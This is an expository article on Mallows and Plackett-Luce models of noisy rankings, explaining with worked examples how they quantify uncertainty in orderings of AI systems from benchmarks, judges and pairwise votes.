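# Mallows and Plackett-Luce models of noisy rankings in the evaluation of AI systems

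## Why is an ordering of evaluated systems uncertain?

The Mallows model and the Plackett-Luce model each assign a probability to every possible ranking of a set of items. In AI evaluation, the items are systems, such as language models, agents or algorithms. An evaluation often ends by ordering systems from best to worst, and anyone who relies on that ordering needs to know how easily other questions, another judge or a second run would have changed it. The two models quantify this. The Mallows model gives rankings lower probability the further they are from one central ordering, called the reference ordering. The Plackett-Luce model gives each system a positive number, called its strength, and builds a ranking from the top down by successive choices.

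Published orderings do conflict. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stands five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's Intelligence Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had the same two systems the other way round, 166 to 164, on the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI. Both indexes boil many benchmarks down to one number, which hides where the conflict arises. A smaller case with invented scores (percentages of correct answers) is easier to follow. Four systems, A to D, take five tasks:

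| System | Maths | Coding | Reading | Science | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 64 | 77 | 71 | 68 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 69 | 66 | 55 |
| C | 61 | 58 | 73 | 49 | 74 |
| D | 54 | 51 | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| **Ranking** | A B C D | B A C D | A C B D | A B D C | C A D B |

No two columns give the same ranking. The average scores (72.4, 67.0, 63.0 and 56.2) give the order A, B, C, D, but the averages alone don't show how close that order was to being different.

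### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark's questions are a sample from the many that its makers could have written, and another sample would have produced different scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and gives the example of two systems that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each system always gave the same answer to the same question, the number it got right would have a standard deviation of about five across fresh draws of 100 questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second system is better. Wang also found that, on many benchmarks, when two systems answer the same N questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of one of them. If the coding task in the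 table had 100 questions, the standard error would be about 4.8 points, and B's lead of 6 points over A would be little more than one standard error.

Systems also vary from run to run. A language model usually samples its answers at random, so it may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. Turning off the random sampling does not remove all of this variation. *MARO* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which outputs varied enough to change rankings even under settings meant to be deterministic.

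Whether run-to-run variation or the limited sample of questions adds more uncertainty depends on what one measures. For a single score, the questions can matter more. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions, run-to-run variation contributed a standard deviation of 0.08 to a score and the limited sample of questions contributed 0.15. Wang compared pairs of systems on the same questions and typically found the reverse. A hard question lowers both systems' scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them, while run-to-run variation is independent for each system. Wang's comparison is more relevant here because an ordering depends only on differences. Evaluators can average run-to-run noise away by running each system several times. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang found that the difference between systems that solve about half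 the problems must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the analyst treats the two scores as unrelated. It must reach 8 if the analyst compares them question by question, and only 2 to 4 if the analyst also averages over repeated runs.

An ordering can also depend on the judge, since many tasks have no answer key and a person or another AI system grades the answers. In *CESBench* (2026), a test of cryptographic engineering, an AI judge gave almost exactly the same scores when it graded the answers again, but a second AI judge scored the answers to one type of task 2.3 points lower. Such a difference can change the ordering only if it is larger for some systems than for others. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that even the same judge model can reach different verdicts under a different prompt.

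The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separated judge noise from run noise by grading the same answers repeatedly and also collecting fresh answers. The variance from fresh answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from regrading. This comparison accounts for how much judges' grades vary on a fixed answer, but not for consistent differences in what judges prefer, which regrading by the same judges cannot reveal.

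Finally, the ordering can change from task to task because tasks require different abilities. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the index for software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a benchmark of eleven professional domains but judged it bad at software engineering. If such a difference is real, more questions and more runs will make it clearer rather than remove it. C's win in dialogue in the invented table might reflect a real difference or might be luck, and one score per system and task is not enough to tell which.

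### Error around a truth, or no single truth

The dispute over how to interpret disagreeing rankings began with voting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, treated votes as judgments about a fact. He assumed that one option really is better and that each voter is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. The purpose of the vote is then to find the better option despite individual errors. Applied to evaluation, this view treats each task's ranking as an error-prone report of one true ordering. With two options and independent voters who are each right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) derives this result from the law of large numbers.

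Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls this the "rationalist" approach and contrasts it with the "relativist" one, which dominated twentieth-century theories of voting. For a relativist, people disagree because they value different things, and a collective ranking is a fair compromise between them. In evaluation, the corresponding view is that systems rank differently on maths and dialogue because the two require different abilities, and neither ranking is a mistake. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, add that when there are several criteria of quality, even the correct pairwise comparisons may form a cycle, so that no ranking is true.

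Condorcet's reading of disagreement as error suits variation from the choice of questions and from repeated runs, because a system's true standing does not change with the random seed. It suits differences between tasks poorly, unless the tasks are treated as interchangeable samples of some general ability. Differences between judges could be error or real disagreement. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that one observer compares the same two handwriting specimens differently on different occasions, which is plainly error. He was more careful about pooling many observers, which he thought safe "if the group is not split in some curious way". Condorcet's argument also needs the errors to be independent. If one judge who favors long answers grades all five tasks, the five rankings will share that bias, and adding a sixth task with the same judge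 will not correct it.

Young shows that under suitable conditions both approaches lead to the same method of combining rankings. The same ordering can therefore be an estimate of a fact for Condorcet and a compromise for the relativist. The relativist's ordering also depends on the mix of tasks, so someone who cares mostly about dialogue has good reason to reject it.

### Measuring disagreement

Either way, we need a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The Kendall distance is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in opposite order. The maths ranking is A B C D and the dialogue ranking is C A D B. Of the six pairs, they disagree on A and C, B and C, and B and D, so the distance is 3. The Kendall distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Here, C A D B becomes A C D B, then A C B D, then A B C D. For four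 systems, the distance ranges from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 6, when one is the reverse of the other.

Condorcet's approach to choosing an ordering from several rankings relies on what statisticians now call likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true. The maximum likelihood estimate is the hypothesis, or parameter value, that makes the observed data most probable. Young gives an example with 100 voters, each right 60% of the time, who split 55 to 45 in favour of option a over option b. 55 of them were right if a is better, and 45 if b is better. The split is therefore (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if a is better, so a is the maximum likelihood estimate. The probability that a is better also depends on how plausible each option was beforehand. Starting from even odds, it is about 98%.

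The same reasoning applies to the table. Five rankings of four systems contain 30 paired comparisons, and the ordering A B C D agrees with 24 of them, more than any other ordering. The Kendall distances from A B C D to the five rankings add up to the six disagreements (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3). If every comparison matches the true ordering with the same probability p, above one half, the maximum likelihood estimates are A B C D for the ordering and 24/30, or 0.8, for p. The next best ordering, A C B D, agrees with 23 comparisons, so the data are only 0.8/0.2 = 4 times more probable under A B C D. Swapping A and B instead would lose three agreements and make the data 4³ = 64 times less probable. The table is therefore fairly good evidence that A ranks above B, but weak evidence about whether B or C is second.

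This calculation treats the 30 comparisons as independent, but they are not fully independent, because a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. The Mallows model keeps Condorcet's idea but allows only consistent rankings.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Many evaluations never collect full rankings. A user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the data are a long list of such votes. The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to turn them into an ordering. It gives every system i a strength $w_i$, a positive number, and sets

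$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, about 0.67, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 4/5. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. The odds multiply along a chain, so 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C make 4 to 1 for A over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the whole model follows from this property if a single number sums up each system. The property allows a leaderboard to place two systems that no voter has compared. It is also a strong assumption, because the formula cannot account for C having a style that does well against A in particular.

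Maximum likelihood estimation finds the strengths that make all the votes together most probable. If only A and B compete and A wins 60 of 90 votes, the estimated ratio of their strengths is 2 to 1. With more systems, a computer searches for the estimates. The search has no finite solution if some system has never lost, because the likelihood keeps rising as that system's strength grows. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite estimates: for every way of dividing the systems into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

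Leaderboards built on pairwise votes commonly use this model, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) notes. *DSArena* (2026) fits a version of it to users' choices between data analyses, with an extra term for any bias voters have toward an answer's position. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies it to Compar:IA, a French site where people choose between chatbots' answers, and rescales the ratings to average 1000, which changes neither the ordering nor the predicted probabilities.

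Thurstone's 1927 theory gave each item a quality that varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal distribution. Soon afterwards the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess, wrote down the formula above, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. The normal and Bradley-Terry versions usually give very similar results, according to Hamilton and colleagues. Both concern pairs, but later models covered whole rankings. *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (Marden, 2017) describes how Colin Mallows built rankings out of paired comparisons in 1957, then simplified the scheme so that the chance of getting a pair right was the same for every pair. In 1959 Duncan Luce started instead from an axiom about choice, which holds that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. For two items, this axiom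 yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Robin Plackett presented the corresponding model for complete rankings in 1975, to describe the order in which horses finish a race. Condorcet's own proposal was understood later still, because his account of the case with more than three options was notoriously obscure. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) identified the proposal as a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking.

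## How does the Mallows model generate a ranking?

The Mallows model has two parameters. One is the reference ordering, and the other is the dispersion φ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how widely rankings scatter around it. If a ranking r lies at Kendall distance d from the reference ordering, its probability is

$$P(r) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{Z}.$$

Each further pair of systems in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. With φ near 0, almost every ranking equals the reference ordering, and with φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. The divisor Z is the sum of $\phi^d$ over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Eight systems have 40,320 possible rankings, but nobody has to add up that many terms, because the sum equals a product with one factor per system:

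$$Z = 1 \cdot (1+\phi)(1+\phi+\phi^2)\cdots(1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{m-1}),$$

where m is the number of systems. For three systems with reference ordering A B C and φ = 0.5, Z is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, and the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order (d) | $\phi^d$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| B A C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| A C B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
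| B C A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C A B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| C B A | 3 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The reference ordering is the most probable ranking, yet it comes up less than 40% of the time.

Many authors write the numerator as $e^{-\theta d}$, with θ = −ln φ. The two forms are equivalent, but a larger θ means less noise, while a larger φ means more. For example, φ = 0.5 corresponds to θ ≈ 0.69. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) uses φ for the quantity called θ here, and in that notation a value such as φ = 2 is valid.

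### Comparing pairs and starting over

In Mallows' scheme of paired comparisons, a judge compares every pair of systems and gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answers form a ranking, the judge reports it. If they contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge throws out all the answers and starts again.

Let p be 2/3. The judge gets all three comparisons right with probability 8/27, which yields A B C. A mistake on A and B alone yields B A C, and a mistake on B and C alone yields A C B, each with probability 4/27. A mistake on A and C alone produces a cycle. Across all eight combinations, cycles have a total probability of 6/27 and rankings 21/27. Among the rounds that produce a ranking, A B C has probability 8/21, or 0.381, which matches the table, as do the probabilities of the other five rankings.

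The match holds for any number of systems. If there are N pairs, the probability that a round yields a particular ranking with d wrong pairs is $p^{N-d}(1-p)^d$, which equals $p^N$ times $((1-p)/p)^d$. The factor $p^N$ is the same for every ranking, so it cancels once the judge discards the cycles. This leaves the Mallows formula with φ = (1 − p)/p, or equivalently p = 1/(1 + φ). Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, use this derivation to show that Condorcet's account of noisy votes and the Mallows model are the same.

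The probability p describes a comparison made on its own. Marden warns that it is not the probability that the finished ranking has the pair in the right order, because discarding cycles changes the odds. In the example, the judge compares A and C correctly 67% of the time, but A finishes above C with probability 16/21, or 76%.

This procedure is a very inefficient way to generate rankings on a computer. At φ = 0.5, it keeps 78% of rounds with three systems, 43% with four, and fewer than one in a thousand with eight.

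### Inserting systems one at a time

A second procedure gives the same probabilities and never has to start over. It takes the systems in reference order and inserts each one into the ranking built so far. The bottom position is the most likely, and each higher position is φ times as likely as the one below it.

A goes in first. With φ = 0.5, B then lands below A with probability 2/3 and above it with probability 1/3. C lands at the bottom, in the middle or at the top with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The ranking C A B requires B to land below A and C to land at the top, which has probability 2/3 × 1/7 = 2/21, or about 0.095.

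This works because each place a new system climbs puts it ahead of one system that should be above it, which adds exactly one wrong pair. Later insertions never change the order of systems already in the list, so the total number of places climbed equals the Kendall distance $d$. Multiplying the insertion probabilities therefore gives a fraction with numerator $\phi^d$ and denominator $1 \cdot (1 + \phi)(1 + \phi + \phi^2) \cdots$. The denominator is the same for every ranking, so it must equal $Z$, and the procedure also proves the formula for $Z$.

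Researchers use the model to create artificial evaluations whose true ordering they know. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, drew a random reference ordering of 8 agents and then 50 task rankings around it, with φ set to 0.3 or 0.6. They assigned the agents scores consistent with each task's ranking and tested how quickly various methods recovered the reference ordering from noisy samples of those scores. At φ = 0.3, averaging each agent's scores was the best method or tied for best. On real results from 57 Atari games, it was the worst of sixteen methods. The Mallows model generates only orderings, so the experimenters had to invent the scores, and success on such data is weak evidence that a method will work on real data.

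### Every pair of neighbours gets the same noise

If X is directly above Y in the reference ordering, the model ranks X above Y with probability 1/(1 + φ), whether they are first and second or 41st and 42nd in that ordering.

To prove this, we can match each ranking that has X above Y with the ranking that swaps the two and leaves every other system in place. X and Y are neighbours in the reference ordering, so any third system belongs either above both or below both, and the swap doesn't change the number of wrong pairs involving it. The swap does put X and Y in the wrong order, which raises the distance by one and multiplies the probability by φ. Every ranking has exactly one partner, so the total probability of the wrong order is φ times that of the right order. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the right order has probability 1/(1 + φ).

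For systems further apart, the probability depends only on how many places separate them. If the gap is g places, it is

$$\frac{g+1}{1-\phi^{g+1}} - \frac{g}{1-\phi^{g}},$$

which is a rearrangement of a formula from Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*. At φ = 0.5 it gives 67% for neighbours, 76% for a gap of two and 84% for a gap of three.

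This is a severe restriction for anyone ranking AI systems, because the model applies the same noise to two closely matched systems as to two that are far apart. Suppose three systems are ranked on each of 100 tasks. A comes first on 95 tasks and last on the other 5, and B beats C on 55 of the 100. The reference ordering is clearly A B C. The maximum likelihood estimate of φ is the value at which the model's expected distance from the reference ordering equals the observed average, which is 0.55 here. That makes φ about 0.285, and the fitted model puts A above B with probability 78% and B above C with probability 78%, while the observed shares were 95% and 55%. More tasks would not help, because no value of φ can produce both shares. The Plackett-Luce model does not have this problem, because it gives each system its own strength.

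### The Kemeny ranking

So far the reference ordering was known. In practice, it is what the evaluator wants to find. Given n observed rankings at distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from a candidate reference ordering, and assuming the rankings are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$(d_1 + \dots + d_n)\ln\phi - n\ln Z.$$

Z does not depend on which ordering is the reference, and ln φ is negative for any φ below 1. The likelihood is therefore highest when the reference is the ordering with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings. This is the Kemeny ranking, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959 on axiomatic grounds. It does not depend on the value of φ, so one can find the ordering first and estimate φ afterwards.

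For the five task rankings in the invented benchmark, the Kemeny ranking is A B C D, at an average distance of 1.2. This gives an estimate for φ of about 0.37 and a probability of 0.73 that two neighbours come out in the right order. The earlier estimate of 0.8 for every pair was too high for neighbours because it pooled them with pairs such as A and D, which are further apart in the ranking and easier to order correctly. The lower probability weakens the evidence for A B C D. The data are 2.7 times as probable under A B C D as under A C B D, rather than 4 times, and 20 times as probable as under B A C D, rather than 64 times.

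The system at the top of the Kemeny ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. Young observed that the two can differ when noise is high, and Procaccia, Reddi and Shah build on this in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. Suppose the systems rank A B C on three tasks and B C A on two. The Kemeny ranking is A B C, with a total distance of 4. The other ordering with A on top, A C B, has a total distance of 9, while the two with B on top have 5 and 6. If all six orderings were equally plausible beforehand and φ is 0.8, B is the best system with probability 44% and A with 41%. At φ = 0.5, A is ahead. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when φ is close enough to 1, the most probable best system is one with the highest Borda count, the total number of times a system finishes above another across all the rankings.

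#### Why it is hard to compute

A computer can try every ordering when there are only a few systems. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did so for five language models, checking all 120 orderings against 15,000 rankings from judges. Ten systems have 3.6 million orderings, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸.

Cleverer searches exist, but none can be fast in every case unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-hard. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved this in 1989 for an unlimited number of rankings. With only two rankings the problem is easy, since either of them is itself a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that four rankings are enough to make it NP-hard. The case of three stayed open until July 2026, when two proofs appeared that it is NP-hard too. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in Peters (2026), *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard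 for Three Voters*, which also has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the result independently and extended it to finding the maximum likelihood reference ordering of the Mallows model. Finding that ordering can therefore be hard in an evaluation with many systems, even if there are only three judges.

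The difficulty comes from cycles among majorities. If most rankings have A above B, most have B above C and most have C above A, any ordering must go against at least one majority. When many cycles overlap, it is hard to find which majorities to overrule to minimize total disagreement with the rankings. Without cycles, the problem is easy because the Kemeny ranking follows the majority on every pair, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains. According to Madarasi, there can be no cycle if, for every pair, more than two-thirds of the rankings agree on the order. At two-thirds or below, the problem can be hard. Benchmarks on which systems differ clearly should therefore cause little trouble, and difficulty is most likely when many systems are nearly equal.

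For difficult cases, *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022) describes an approximation by Fligner and Verducci that sorts the systems by average position, then checks whether swapping any two neighbours raises the likelihood. In the invented benchmark, the average positions of A, B, C and D are 1.4, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.6, so sorting already gives the Kemeny ranking, and no swap raises the likelihood.

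Lu and Boutilier show that when each judge has compared only some of the pairs, even computing the Mallows likelihood for a given reference ordering and φ is intractable in general. This is one reason researchers have often preferred the Plackett-Luce model for incomplete data.

### φ depends on the number of systems

It is tempting to read φ as a measure of how much a set of tasks disagrees, and to compare it between leaderboards. That only works if they rank the same number of systems. The expected distance between a ranking and the reference ordering is

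$$E[d] = \frac{m\phi}{1-\phi} - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i\,\phi^i}{1-\phi^i}.$$

At φ = 0.6 with 8 systems, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is 6.9 of 28, or about 25%. With 80 systems and the same φ, it is 115 of 3,160, or about 3.6%. For a quarter of the pairs to be in the wrong order with 80 systems, φ would have to be about 0.93.

The same φ produces very different amounts of overall disagreement in short and long lists because, for a given φ, the chance that two systems appear in the wrong order depends only on the gap between them in the reference ordering. Two systems picked at random from a list of 8 are three places apart on average, and at φ = 0.6 the model puts a pair with that gap in the right order 77% of the time. In a list of 80 the average gap is 27 places, and a gap of ten is enough for 98%. The noise at the top and between neighbours is similar in both lists.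 For example, the top system in the reference ordering comes first with probability 41% among 8 systems and 40% among 80.

Boehmer and colleagues checked whether real rankings behave like this. They measured how much the rankings disagreed within each of several collections, which included weekly rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and the stages of the Tour de France. They approximated this disagreement because the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute. It stayed about level as the number of items grew, whereas with a fixed φ it should have fallen towards zero. For the Spotify charts, the estimate of φ was around 0.6 for collections of 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 for collections of 160, although nothing suggests that listeners are less consistent about longer charts.

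Their explanation is that a fixed φ treats additional items as weaker than all the existing ones. By symmetry, a fixed φ would work equally well if they were all stronger. But a new system often lands in the middle of a leaderboard. If it lands between two neighbours, A and B, then at φ = 0.5 the probability that A finishes above B rises from 67% to 76%, even though neither system has changed.

Boehmer and colleagues recommend a normalised dispersion instead, which is the expected distance divided by its value when all rankings are equally likely (half of all pairs). At φ = 0.6 this is 0.49 for 8 systems and 0.07 for 80. Some software and papers get much of the same benefit by dividing the parameter by the number of items. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model*, write the numerator as $e^{-(\alpha/m)d}$. With the Kendall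 distance, the α that puts 25% of pairs in the wrong order for 8 systems puts about 30% in the wrong order for 80, compared with 3.6% when φ is held at 0.6. The arithmetic is the same for AI systems as for football, music and cycling, so a published φ means little without the number of systems.

### Letting the noise vary by position

The generalised Mallows model, which Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci introduced in 1986, relaxes the assumption of equal noise. It builds the ranking from the top. At each stage it picks one of the remaining systems and counts how many it has skipped that rank higher in the reference ordering. For the ranking B C A with reference ordering A B C, the first stage picks B and skips A, and the second picks C and skips A again. The total of 2 skips is the Kendall distance between the two orderings.

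Each stage j has its own dispersion $\phi_j$, and the probability of skipping r systems at that stage is

$$\frac{\phi_j^{\,r}}{1+\phi_j+\dots+\phi_j^{\,m-j}}.$$

If all the $\phi_j$ are equal, this is the ordinary Mallows model, as *Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (2012) notes. If they differ, the model can describe one system that is far ahead of the rest. In the example with 100 tasks, the estimates are about 0.07 for the first stage and 0.92 for the second. A then comes first with probability 93%, and the better of the two remaining systems comes second with probability 52%. The ordinary model had to give both neighbouring pairs the same probability, 78%.

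This version of the model has one parameter for every position except the last. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* calls this "in many cases too flexible", and with a few dozen tasks and as many systems there is a real danger of overfitting. The parameters also describe noise at each position rather than in each system, so an erratic system in the middle of the list, very good on some tasks and very bad on others, has no parameter of its own. Lu and Boutilier describe a variant based on the insertion procedure, in which each system has its own φ when it goes into the list, so some systems are more likely than others to be placed above better ones.

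### Other distances

The Kendall distance counts every wrong pair equally. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, object that swapping the top two results of a web search matters far more to users than swapping the 91st and 92nd. It also takes no notice of whether three wrong pairs come from one system's long jump or from several shorter moves. Other distances can replace it in the formula, and they often disagree about which rankings are unusual. With reference ordering A B C D, two rankings at the same Kendall distance compare as follows:

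| Distance | What it counts | D A B C | C B A D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | pairs in the wrong order | 3 | 3 |
| Footrule | places moved, summed over systems | 6 | 4 |
| Spearman | squares of places moved, summed | 12 | 8 |
| Hamming | systems out of place | 4 | 2 |
| Cayley | exchanges of any two systems needed to restore the order | 3 | 1 |

The Kendall version gives D A B C, in which the last system moves to the top, the same probability as C B A D. All the other versions make D A B C less probable than C B A D.

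Alimohammadi and Asgari use the data to select a distance from a family. For each distance, they take the number of places each item has moved, raise it to a power α, and add up the results. Setting α = 1 gives the footrule, and α = 2 gives Spearman's distance. A larger α makes long moves rarer relative to short ones. They estimated α at about 1.09 for rankings of American college basketball teams and 0.44 for football teams, where long moves were more common. The right distance may differ just as much between kinds of AI benchmark.

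Changing the distance also changes which part of the calculation is difficult. With the Kendall distance, Z is a simple product, but the best reference ordering is hard to find. With the footrule, fast methods can find the best ordering by matching systems to positions with the smallest total distance, but Z has no convenient formula. Vitelli and colleagues could compute Z exactly only for up to 50 items with the footrule and 14 with Spearman's distance, and approximated it by random sampling beyond that. Alimohammadi and Asgari have since shown how to approximate Z efficiently, with guaranteed accuracy, for every α of 1 or more. They also prove that, as the number of rankings grows, the footrule's best ordering converges to the true reference ordering even if a different α in their family generated the data.

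## How does the Plackett-Luce model generate a ranking?

The Plackett-Luce model fills a ranking from the top. It picks the first system with probability proportional to its strength w, removes it, and picks the next in the same way from those that remain, until one system is left. If $r_1$ is the system in first place, $r_2$ the system in second, and so on down to $r_m$, the ranking has probability

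$$P(r) = \frac{w_{r_1}}{w_{r_1}+\dots+w_{r_m}} \times \frac{w_{r_2}}{w_{r_2}+\dots+w_{r_m}} \times \cdots \times \frac{w_{r_{m-1}}}{w_{r_{m-1}}+w_{r_m}}.$$

Suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. The model picks A first with probability 4/7. It then picks B over C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A B C has probability 8/21. The last column of the table gives the Mallows probabilities at φ = 0.5 for comparison.

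| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A C B | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| B A C | 2/7 | 4/5 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B C A | 2/7 | 1/5 | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C A B | 1/7 | 2/3 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| C B A | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

With these numbers the models differ only when B comes first. In the Plackett-Luce model, A is still four times as strong as C after B is removed, so the odds of A ranking above C are 4 to 1. In the Mallows model, removing B makes A and C neighbours, and neighbours always have odds of 2 to 1 at this φ.

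As in the Bradley-Terry model, only the ratios of the strengths matter. If we rescale them to sum to 1, each strength is the probability that its system comes first. Many authors work with log-strengths, which can be negative. In *A Bayesian Plackett-Luce model in Stan applied to pinball championship data*, Bååth (2024) estimated log-strengths for 80 players from 480 four-player matches. The best player had a log-strength of 0.67 and the three weakest had about −0.5 each, yet the best player would win only 53% of matches between these four.

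### Luce's choice axiom

The formula satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one system over another do not depend on which other systems are available. The probabilities of choosing A and B from the same set have the same denominator, so their ratio is always $w_A/w_B$.

Luce also proved the converse, that the axiom allows no other formula for a single choice, provided no choice has probability zero. Let each system's strength be its probability of being the first choice from the full set. By the axiom, the odds between two systems in any smaller set must equal the ratio of their strengths. Since the probabilities in that set sum to 1, each system's probability must be its strength divided by the total strength of the set.

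*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that the axiom places no constraint on data made up only of paired comparisons, because no two systems appear together in more than one set. Pairwise votes can test whether the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, but not whether the odds between two systems would stay the same if a third were added.

The same independence extends to whole rankings. To find the probability that A finishes above B among three systems, we add up the three rankings in which it does. A B C and A C B together have probability $w_A/S$, where S is the sum of all three strengths. C A B has probability $w_C/S$ times $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. The total is

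$$\frac{w_A}{S}\left(1+\frac{w_C}{w_A+w_B}\right) = \frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B}.$$

In the example, A finishes above B with probability 2/3 whether or not C takes part. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that this holds for any number of systems. If some are deleted from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the rest still follow a Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths. The Mallows model lacks this property, since adding a system between A and B in its central ranking changes the odds between them. Whether AI systems satisfy Luce's choice axiom is an empirical question.

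### A race and a noisy score

The same probabilities arise from a race in which all the systems start together and each finishes after an exponentially distributed time with rate equal to its strength w. A system still running finishes within the next short interval dt with probability w dt, no matter how long it has been running. A, with strength 4, takes 1/4 of a unit of time on average, and C, with strength 1, takes a full unit.

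The probability that system i finishes first is the probability that it finishes at time t while all the others are still running, added up over all t:

$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t}\prod_{j\neq i} e^{-w_j t}\,dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The first system to finish is the model's first choice. The time the other systems have already spent running doesn't affect how much longer they will take, so they are effectively starting afresh, and the next to finish is a new choice among them. The race also makes Hunter's result easy to see, because removing C doesn't change A's or B's time.

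The negative logarithm of a system's finishing time is a score equal to the system's log-strength plus random noise, and the system with the highest score ranks first. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. *PLR* (2026), a method for choosing the order of the examples in a language model's prompt, uses these scores to draw random orders quickly. For each item, a program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes −ln(−ln u), and adds the log-strength. It then sorts the items from highest to lowest score.

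Suppose the draws for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The noise is then −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. Adding the log-strengths 1.39, 0.69 and 0 gives scores of 1.20, 2.19 and 0.37, so the ranking is B A C. In the race, the same draws give finishing times of 0.30, 0.11 and 0.69, which produce the same order.

Thurstone's theory has the same structure but uses normal noise. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) asked which noise distributions reproduce Luce's axiom when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Several distributions do if people choose only between pairs, but only Gumbel noise does if they also choose from sets of three.

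Yellott explains why the Gumbel distribution is special. If someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, offering ten identical servings of each instead of one should not change how often that person picks coffee. Within Thurstone's scheme, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every set of drinks and every number of servings. The highest of ten Gumbel scores also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by ln 10. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so the choice probabilities don't change.

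### What equal, independent noise rules out

A system's strength moves its scores up or down but does not change their spread. The noise is independent across systems and has a standard deviation of about 1.28 for each. A's log-strength is 0.69 higher than B's, or about half a standard deviation.

Independence is less restrictive than it may seem, because a hard task that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect on the ranking. But the model cannot represent luck that only some systems share, as when two versions of one language model do well on the same tasks.

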